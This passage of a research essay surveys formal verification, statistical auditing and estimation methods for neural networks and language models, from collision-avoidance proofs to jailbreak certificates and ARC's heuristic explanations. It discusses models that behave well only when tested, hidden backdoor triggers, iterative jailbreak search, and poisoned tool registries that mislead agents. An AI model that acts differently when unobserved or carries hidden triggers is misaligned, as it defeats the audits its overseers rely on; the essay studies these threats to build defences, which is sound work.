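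The system also needs a safe fallback when the check fails. A pump can sound an alarm and a car can sometimes stop, but an aircraft on a collision course cannot wait. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a solution for collision avoidance that keeps parts of the original lookup table alongside the network. If the current input falls in one of a set of stored boxes, the software returns the table's answer. Otherwise it uses the network's. Engineers could use the same design for the boxes that an audit refuted or left unknown, though the table would lose its advantage if there were too many such boxes.

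This works because ACAS Xu already has a table with a trusted answer for every situation. Few other AI systems do, and people usually train a network because they have no such table. A fallback that does very little makes the system useless whenever the fallback takes over, and an attacker may be able to trigger it.

Developers can also extend the domain. If φ holds on D₁ and on D₂, it holds on their union. Developers can therefore record the inputs that fail the run-time check, audit the region around them and add the proved boxes to the list. The old proofs remain valid until the network changes. If developers retrain it, as Katz and colleagues planned to do after the violation of property 8, they have to prove everything again. For ACAS Xu that now takes minutes, but for larger networks repeating the proofs may be most of the work.

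For some controllers, a verifier can prove that the system never leaves a safe region. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of this kind, cersyve, which has nine control tasks with two to six state variables each. A second network marks out a set S of states as safe. The verifier must prove, for the whole bounded state space, that every state in S respects the safety limits and that the controller's next step from any state in S leads to another state in S. By induction, a system that starts in S then stays there. Three tools settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The argument depends on a mathematical model of how the system moves, so an unexpected gust of wind could still push a real aircraft out of S.

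### Which alignment properties fit

An audit needs a domain that someone can describe exactly and a property that a computer can evaluate. Limits on what a controller may do in stated conditions usually meet both requirements. But there is sometimes a simpler way to enforce such limits. The pump's designers could cap the rate at 0.1 millilitres per hour for each kilogram, which would guarantee the property for any network. Melo and colleagues suggest this approach for outputs in general.

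Audits are more useful when no one can check a property by looking at a single output. For example, a bank might require, for fairness, that a network which scores loan applications gives the same result when only the applicant's sex changes. One application cannot show whether this holds, but a verifier can compare two copies of the network over every income, debt and age in a stated range. This doubles the number of units, and when Katz and colleagues tried the approach for robustness over a whole domain, it worked only on small networks. Audits also help when the designers have no good default to replace a bad output. For example, a pilot who knows that "clear of conflict" is wrong still does not know which way to turn.

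Properties of language are a harder case, as the competition's safeNLP benchmark illustrates. Its networks are small filters that recognise certain kinds of question, including whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers took each question, produced variations with the same meaning and converted every variation into a point with 30 coordinates. The domain for each question is the smallest box that contains all its points, and the filter must recognise every point in the box. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

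Neither result clearly applies to real sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof covers only the box, which someone can leave by rephrasing the question. The proofs are sound, but their domain only approximates what the designers care about, which is every way of asking the question.

Honesty and the pursuit of what people intend can't currently be audited this way, because neither has a specification and the relevant inputs include almost any text or sequence of events. An audit also can't show how a system behaves outside the audited domain. The CoinRun agents would have passed an audit limited to levels with the coin at the end, and a network with a hidden backdoor would pass any audit that left out the trigger.

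Inside the domain, however, an audit has an advantage over testing that matters for alignment. Researchers worry that a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. That strategy would not help the model pass a sound audit, because the proof covers every input in the domain, including those that arrive after deployment. To behave differently later, the model would need some sign in its input that the test was over, and the proof also covers any inputs in the domain that contain that sign.

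## What can be guaranteed about a large language model?

A collision-avoidance network has five inputs with known ranges, whereas a large language model takes text as input. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. A computer that tried a billion billion prompts every second would need about 3 × 10^24 years to try them all.

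At each step of writing an answer, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a thousand harmless answers and then a harmful one. A useful specification has to limit a probability, such as the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt.

### Why bounds loosen in transformers

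Bound propagation also works on transformers, but the ranges widen faster than in simpler networks. The main cause is attention, the step in which each position in a text collects information from the others. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the standard formula:

*softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.*

The matrices Q, K and V all depend on the text, and d is a fixed number. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the rows of V. A verifier therefore has to multiply uncertain values by each other twice, once to compute QKᵀ and again to apply the weights to V, whereas in an ordinary layer it multiplies uncertain values by known weights.

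As in the two-unit networks, a verifier can also fail to account for how these values depend on one another. Suppose two positions have scores between −1 and 1, and both carry the value 1. Their weighted average is always 1. But each weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, so a verifier that treats the weights as independent and adds their ranges gets 0.24 to 1.76.

Depth makes this worse, as in other networks. If each layer only doubled the excess width, 32 layers would multiply it by more than four billion. Long before the last layer, the bounds on the scores become so wide that a softmax weight could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

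*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) removes part of this slack. Raising one position's score pulls the average towards that position's value. The average is therefore highest when positions with values above the average have their maximum scores and positions with values below it have their minimum scores. A verifier can sort the n values and try about n cut-off points, instead of 2^n combinations of high and low scores. In the two-position example this gives exactly 1. The paper proves that no sound method can do better from the score ranges alone. A tighter bound would have to use information about how the scores vary together and how they relate to the values. The method certified more images than earlier methods, but only on small attention models for standard image collections such as handwritten digits.

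A language model with 70 billion parameters is nearly a million times the size of the vision transformers on which the 2026 competition's winner left many problems unsolved. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verifiers of this kind do not suit modern language models, because they don't scale, lose too much precision and need weights that companies keep private.

### Exact bounds for a single prompt

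An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by fixing the prompt. One run of the model then gives the probability of every possible next token, and the only remaining task is to determine how much of the total probability belongs to harmful answers.

Suppose a verifier has explored a model's most likely answers in full. Harmless answers account for 0.85 of the probability and harmful ones for 0.04, while the remaining 0.11 is unexplored. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore between 0.04 and 0.15. Further exploration can only narrow this range, and the bounds hold whenever the verifier stops.

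*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier built on this principle. The verifier always extends the most probable unfinished answer, and the paper proves that this order needs the fewest runs of the model to settle every answer with a probability above some threshold ε. The number of runs stays manageable because unfinished answers of the same length exclude one another, so fewer than 1/ε of them can have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and answers of up to 32 tokens, the verifier has fewer than 32,000 unfinished answers to extend, compared with 10^160 possible answers.

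BEAVER was tested on five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In one task the models completed code, and a rule-based detector looked for insecure lines. In another they continued provocative texts, and a classifier judged whether the result was toxic. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions meant to bring out bad behaviour. The table counts a prompt as risky if BEAVER proved that the chance of a bad answer is above 10%, and as safe if it proved that the chance is at most 10%.

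| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: undecided | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

These proofs cover models with up to 70 billion parameters and take about two minutes per prompt. But a model can count as safe here even if one answer in ten is bad. To prove a limit of one in a million, the verifier would have to classify all but a millionth of the probability as harmless. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, it left 22% of the probability unexplored on average. Proving that a model is unsafe is easier, since the verifier only has to find bad answers whose combined probability exceeds the threshold.

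The answers were at most 32 tokens long, and longer answers take more computation to check. An auditor needs the model's exact token probabilities, which rules out most outside audits of commercial models. The proof is only as reliable as the detector or classifier used to identify bad answers.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful answers more directly. They adjust the model's internal values to make such answers more likely, then add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find under the original model. The total is a valid lower bound on the chance of harm, even if the search is crude. The method can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because failing to find harmful answers doesn't prove there are none.

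### Three million clean tests

To cover many prompts at once, auditors mostly rely on statistics. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the prompts from some distribution. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is 3/n or more, then

*(1 − p)^n ≤ (1 − 3/n)^n < e^−3 ≈ 0.0498.*

An auditor who concludes from n clean tests that the failure rate is below 3/n will be wrong at most 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

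The formula does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts, so the method works for any language model, including one that the auditor can only query. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% only raises the limit from 3/n to 6.9/n, but lowering the limit tenfold always takes ten times as many tests.

When some tests fail, auditors use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which generalises this calculation. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which divides the permitted error between a lower and an upper limit, so their upper limit with no failures is about 3.7/n.

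A developer can invalidate the calculation by testing one version after another until one passes. If every version fails at a rate of 3/n, each has a 5% chance of passing, and after 14 attempts at least one is more likely than not to have passed. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies settings for a safety filter, avoids this by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the settings it tests. With 20 settings and a total of 5%, each gets 0.25%, and the limit on each setting's failure rate rises from 3/n to 6/n.

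The bound also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a request without trying to get round the safeguards could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

A person or program also has to judge which answers are failures. If the judge detects only 80% of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If it never detects some kind of failure, the limit doesn't cover that kind. If the judge is too strict, people have to check its false alarms, and one per thousand answers means 3,000 in three million tests. Agarwal places all current evaluations of alignment in this statistical category, and without an agreed target for alignment, there is nothing to check the judges against.

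Finally, the model must behave the same way in testing as it does in use. If it doesn't, no number of tests will show how it behaves with users. A proof over a bounded domain does not have this weakness.

Even a valid limit of one in a million on a model's failure rate may not be good enough. Angell and colleagues note that a model with that failure rate and a million queries a day would produce one harmful answer a day on average. At a billion queries a day, it would produce a thousand.

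### Certifying an agent's choice of tools

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) applies this kind of statistics to AI agents that choose among software tools, such as calendar or database functions. Agents often find these tools in open registries, where anyone can publish. In the main set-up, a search program narrowed 300 tools to ten, and the language model Llama-3.1 8B picked one.

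Each trial began with a random user request and lasted ten rounds. In every round, another language model added five tools to the pool, taking into account what the agent had picked in the previous round. In one test, the added tools had labels such as "[official]" or "v2" but did nothing. In another, they were near-copies that could push the right tool out of the top ten. A trial counted as a success only if the agent picked a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

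After 1,000 independent trials, the researchers were 95% confident that the agent's chance of success was at most about 20% in each of these two tests. Roughly 180 successes would give that limit. Near-copies pushed the reference tool out of the top ten in 89% of trials. The limit stayed below 50% even when the researchers made sure a suitable tool was always among the ten, so the search program was not the only weak point. None of the five countermeasures they tried brought the agent close to its normal performance on these two tests.

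The criterion is strict, since an agent that chose correctly 85% of the time, independently in each round, would also get through all ten rounds in only 20% of trials. That may be the right standard where one wrong choice can expose private data, but it makes the agent look less reliable than its error rate per choice does.

This certificate shows that a system is unreliable, and such certificates depend less on the choice of distribution than certificates of safety do. A buyer has good reason to reject an agent that usually fails under one realistic set of conditions, but success under those conditions would be weak evidence of how the agent performs under any others.

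Chaudhary and colleagues designed a programming language, Lumos, for describing such distributions so that the samples are independent. They used it to show that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave wrong and unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. Statistics can also extend BEAVER's exact bounds to a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random for a task about leaking e-mail addresses and proved a separate bound for each. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that every one of the five models was risky on at least 42% of the distribution.

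### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure happens once in a billion runs, ordinary sampling will almost never find it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs.

Importance sampling draws more of the prompts that cause a rare failure, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain word appears, and the word appears in one prompt in a million. A tester can draw prompts so that half contain the word, and count each failure as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 of a failure. In 1,000 prompts there will be about 500 failures, for a weighted total of 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million.

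Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate the probability of harmful answers to a fixed request. They altered a model's internal values to make it less safe, sampled its answers and reweighted each one by its probability in the original model. This matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

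Testing only one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. However, the 74% figure is sensitive to errors by the judge that classifies the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe.

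*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, studies failures that depend on rare inputs. The researchers tested methods for estimating how often a random text would make a small transformer choose a particular next token. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured those probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of text, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

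Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the token. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, split the model's final internal values into two uncorrelated parts and recombined the parts from different runs as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did not need to find any input likely to produce the token.

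Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it can only count failures that it finds. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given code, but it is easy to estimate the probability that a random input will produce it by treating the codes as random. A hidden backdoor could be just as hard to find, so an estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed.

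*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested the same three models again. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often did give zero, while quadratic logit decomposition gave estimates that were too high. The paper's own method was closer on average, but its estimates varied more. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best choice depends on the use, and that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer to overestimate. The evidence is weak for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in the runs used to calculate the "true" values.

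These are all estimates, not guarantees, because none has a proven upper limit. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that a calculation from the weights can be more efficient than sampling in networks with random weights, but nobody has shown this for a trained language model.

Wu and Hilton hope that such methods could eventually expose a model that behaves well only in training. A tester would choose a distribution that gives every possible real-world input at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to be strict enough that the model could never meet it by accident.

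### When someone chooses the prompts

A limit on the average failure rate offers little protection against an attacker. Suppose all 10^50 ten-token prompts are equally likely and the model fails on at most one in a million. As many as 10^44 prompts could still cause a failure, and the attacker needs only one. Attackers also search systematically rather than at random, changing a prompt step by step and keeping the changes that bring them closer to a harmful answer.

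An auditor can include attackers in the distribution of test conversations. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations in which the next question moved closer to a dangerous topic if the model had answered and further away if it had refused. Across all the types of conversation they tested, the certified lower limit on the chance of a catastrophic answer reached 70% for the worst model. But even a low figure would apply only to these simulated attackers, and a real attacker may use a different strategy.

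Certified defences aim to protect a prompt against every change up to a stated size. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, a defence against strings of characters that attackers add to a request to stop the model from refusing. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in these strings can reduce their success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt, runs the model on each and combines the answers by majority vote. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that most of them do is about 0.03%. If the chance per copy is 60%, however, voting raises the chance of a harmful result to about 75%.

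The guarantee depends on how fragile the attack is. The original certificate assumes that an attack never works once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this by allowing the attack a small probability ε of success, but an auditor still has to know ε. It also assumes that the attacker cannot adapt the string to the random changes. An attack written in ordinary language, such as a plausible cover story, may still work after a few characters change.

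Deleting most of the text in each copy of a prompt gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attack being fragile. In a simple version, the defence keeps a random 20 tokens of a 200-token prompt in each copy. If an attacker replaces any five tokens, 59% of the copies contain none of them, so the attack can affect at most 41%. If 95% of the copies of the original prompt led to a refusal, at least 54% still will, whatever the replacements are. There are more than 10^27 ways to choose the 20 tokens, so in practice the defence would have to estimate the 95% from a sample, and the guarantee would hold only at a stated confidence level.

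*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate defence of this type, which leaves the fixed parts of the prompt intact and trains the model to cope with missing text. On Llama-3, it reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. With a defence that altered individual characters, the model kept only 74.3%.

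The 1.2% is a test result, whereas the certificate covers every attack within the permitted number of changes, including those nobody has thought of. The certificate doesn't cover the same request in entirely new words. A stable response can still be wrong, as a robust image label can. If the model would answer a harmful request, the vote makes that answer stable too.

Developers of an assistant with a narrow job can limit its answers rather than the changes to its prompts. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) proposes a method that puts an upper bound on the probability that an assistant, such as a customer-support bot, produces text outside its intended subject. The bound applies even to prompts designed to elicit such text, and the method caused few extra refusals in the paper's tests. A support bot can still do harm within its subject, for instance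 by promising a refund that the company doesn't offer.

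## Can knowing how a network works make proofs shorter?

A trained network comes without the designer's reasoning that helps people verify ordinary programs. Mechanistic interpretability could supply a substitute by working out, from a network's weights and internal values, what procedure the network follows. A proof could then use that knowledge to skip most of the cases that a verifier would otherwise have to check.

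### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task small enough to check on every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

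Each network has one attention step and no ReLU layers. It scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. The researchers found that the networks give larger numbers more attention and then copy what they attend to into the answer. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so for the input [5, 9, 3, 7], the 9 gets about 92% of the weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path that carries the last number around the attention step.

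Each proof combines a calculation with a mathematical argument that the calculation never returns more than a network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the calculation on a particular network therefore gives a proved lower bound on that network's accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps in the calculation. Possible calculations range from always returning zero, which is a valid but useless bound, to running the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy.

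### Which part of the mechanism saves which work

The first large saving comes from the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the input [5, 9, 3, 7] and the wrong answer 7, and ignore the order of the numbers for now. The network avoids this mistake if the score for 7 minus the score for 9 is negative. Multiplying that difference by the total weight, which is positive, doesn't change its sign and turns it into a sum with one term for each number in the input:

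*T(9) + T(7) + T(5) + T(3).*

This sum lies exactly halfway between T(9) + T(7) + 2T(5) and T(9) + T(7) + 2T(3), so if both are negative, the sum is too. A verifier that has checked the inputs [5, 9, 5, 7] and [3, 9, 3, 7] can therefore skip [5, 9, 3, 7]. It needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

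Next, the verifier can avoid checking every order of the numbers separately. Order has so little effect that the verifier can assume the worst order for each set of numbers and lose little accuracy. It also computes a few tables once, such as a table of how much each number adds to the score of each answer, and looks the values up instead of running the network again.

Shorter proofs also use the attention pattern. If the largest number is 50, numbers far below it get very little weight. The verifier can group these numbers and assume the worst contribution any of them could make. If the answer is still right, it is right for the whole group.

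| Proof | Arithmetic operations (about) | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with small numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with worst cases added naively | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 4 million | 0.0003% |

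The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Each further reduction in computation loses much more accuracy.

The gap between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from a small algebraic step. Suppose a score has two parts, −10y and 10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is z, which is never below −1. A verifier that minimises each part separately, as interval arithmetic does, ignores the fact that both depend on the same y and gets −10 − 1 = −11. If it first moves 10y into the other part, the minimums are 0 and −1, and the bound is exact. A researcher who knows the mechanism can tell which parts vary with which number, and so where this step will help.

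### Proof length as a measure of understanding

An explanation in words can sound right and still leave out much of what a network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, lists as an open question how confident anyone can be in an explanation when several fit the same behaviour. Compact proofs offer one way to compare them. One explanation is better than another if it leads to a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, or to the same bound with a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats tightness as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and proof length as a measure of its simplicity.

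Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone would still have to measure after accepting what the proof assumes about the network's structure. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each of 64 scores on each of 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000.

A mistaken explanation can't make such a proof unsound. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, require their verifier to return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation leads to a poor bound. But a poor bound can also come from clumsy algebra, as the table shows, so it is only weak evidence against an explanation. A tight bound from a short proof is good evidence for one.

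Wu and colleagues used the method to settle a disagreement about networks that learn to combine members of a mathematical group. Two earlier papers had explained these networks differently. One such group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in turn.

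Wu and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed. In their account, the score of a candidate answer z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ means undoing x, and this expression has only 120 possible values. For an ideal network with this symmetry, a verifier could check 120 scores in total, instead of 120 for each of the 14,400 pairs of inputs. It would then have to bound how far the real network's scores differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the ideal network and no score differs by more than 2 in the real one, it still leads by at least 1.

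The resulting proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Neither earlier explanation gave a useful bound, so the new one is clearly better for those networks. For the rest, a weaker bound could mean that the new explanation fits them less well or that the proof is too loose. Yip and colleagues, whose work Wu and colleagues describe, did something similar for addition on a clock face. They found that the ReLU units together approximate an integral, and used this to bound the network's error in linear time.

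### Small errors in the worst case

No explanation fits a trained network perfectly, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. This caused trouble for Gross and colleagues even with one attention step. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and it is very close to a simple pattern in which the score rises with the number. Each matrix is also close to a simple pattern, with a small remainder. But when the researchers bounded each remainder separately and assumed the worst about how the remainders combine, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

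Suppose 10,000 errors are each either +0.001 or −0.001. Their total will be about 0.1 if the signs are random, because most of the errors cancel, but 10 if every sign is positive. A proof must allow for a total of 10 unless we can show that the errors cancel. We could show this by adding them up one by one, but the proof was supposed to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why the errors cancel.

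With more layers the problem compounds. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a bound of this form for the error ε after layer l:

*ε(l) ≤ K × ε(l − 1) + δ(l).*

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ is the error that the explanation adds at that layer. If K is 3 and δ is only 0.01 at every layer, the error bound after ten layers is about 295.

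That paper also addresses a more practical obstacle. Researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe another network's internal values at many layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper shows how, in principle, one procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes.

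Much of δ comes from features that interact. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the input of a ReLU unit and another adds −3. Separately, they produce outputs of 2 and 0, but together they produce max(0, −1) = 0, so adding the separate outputs gives an error of 2. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted on average for only 30% of the features' total effect on a unit. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this to 80% but made its description of the model's internal values about 20% less accurate. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the performance that the full description preserved, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

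These explanations are better, but they don't yet provide a proof. The paper gives useful bounds within a single layer, but not for the whole model.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) pursue a smaller goal in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from an observation about attention on one input, such as which positions get the most weight, and prove that it holds for every input in a small region around that input. This makes the explanation more trustworthy, but somebody would still have to connect it to the network's outputs.

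### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on finding the largest of four numbers and drew a pessimistic lesson from it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal", because a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including accidental ones. Showing that there is no hidden pattern is often much harder than finding one. For example, mathematicians had no proof in 2024 that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that estimate.

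ARC wants to allow that kind of reasoning about networks. A heuristic explanation treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, which then changes the estimate. For the 10,000 small errors, the first estimate of the total is zero, give or take 0.1. If someone notices that all the signs are positive, the estimate becomes 10. ARC made such an estimate for the largest-number networks, roughly following the cubic proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. This estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

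A looser standard of argument needs some other protection against bad explanations. ARC's proposal is to count surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss:

*total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.*

The first term, which counts the details the explanation must take as given, corresponds to proof length, and the second corresponds to the tightness of the bound.

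ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to state. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times out of four, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The explanation and the remaining surprise add up to about 107 bits.

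The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and "A or not A" is always true. Describing the matching gates takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. Here the best explanation is also a proof, though ARC does not expect that in general. A table listing all 256 outputs would take 256 bits, so it would explain nothing.

### What an estimator should do

ARC's later *Competing with sampling* sets a more concrete target, a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For every network design, there should be an estimator that uses a network's weights, plus an explanation at most about as long as the weights, to estimate the network's average output. The estimator should be at least as fast and as accurate as averaging the network's outputs over a given number of random inputs. An explanation could meet this standard by simply containing the answer,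 so the full version requires good estimates across many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. The rule of thumb is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs out of 2^n. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2^n, because it counts the hundred observed outputs and keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator must receive that explanation before it can return 1.

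The main result so far concerns networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of the values layer by layer, without ever running the network. For ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities with less than 30% error when they were a hundred times too small for sampling to detect with a similar amount of arithmetic. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

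The method stops working once a network is trained, because it tracks only the simplest correlations. Those are the important ones when the weights are random, but training can make much more complicated ones matter. ARC has reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained.

### A fault on one input in 16.8 million

Suppose someone alters one of the largest-number networks so that it also fails on [17, 4, 52, 8]. A proof that the network is at least 95.3% accurate allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers, so it would remain valid without revealing the change. The researcher could instead try to prove that a particular kind of failure never happens, since the method works for any definable measure of performance. That proof would rightly fail for the altered network, but it would also fail for many unaltered ones, because the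 method counts any unexplained remainder that might be a hidden trigger as if it were one.

A heuristic estimate of the failure rate can be too low, which is the more dangerous error. This happens if nobody has noticed the trigger, because the estimator treats the unexplained weights as if they don't work together. Once an explanation identifies the weights that respond to the trigger, the estimator can include the failure even if nobody has tried that input.

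ARC's own illustration has the same weakness. A catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million and assumed to be independent. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, whose product is 10^−18, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 samples. But if the three conditions always occur together and no one has found the connection, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

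Someone may also have hidden the connection on purpose, using cryptographic methods that defeat any efficient analysis of the weights. ARC therefore plans to observe training and record each piece of structure as it forms, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. That could work for a developer, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would not have the record.

ARC also hopes to use the estimates in training. A very rare catastrophe may never occur during ordinary training, so the network wouldn't learn to avoid it, but developers could train the network to reduce the catastrophe's estimated probability. This would also reward the network for any error that makes the estimate too low, so the estimator would have to stay accurate even when the network is trained against it. If anyone could produce a sound proof, it would not have this problem.

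### Large models

Neither approach has yet explained the behaviour of a large trained model well enough to bound or estimate it. The crosscoder proof gives no useful bound even for a complete model of 33 million parameters, and ARC's estimator does not yet work on trained networks with several layers. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the centre's executive director, writes that nobody can, for example, use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how many random mathematics problems from a simple distribution it will solve, although anyone can measure this by testing the model.

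Christiano thinks it very likely that such explanations exist. The approach also assumes that finding one is not much harder than training the model, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

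An estimate, like a proof, needs a specification. The ARC researcher says the most neglected part of the centre's agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

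## Can a guarantee cover effects in the world?

Even a complete explanation of a neural network would describe only how it turns inputs into outputs. Whether an instruction to switch off a generator causes a blackout also depends on demand, the weather and the other generators. To prove anything about blackouts, engineers have to describe these mathematically as well.

### The three components

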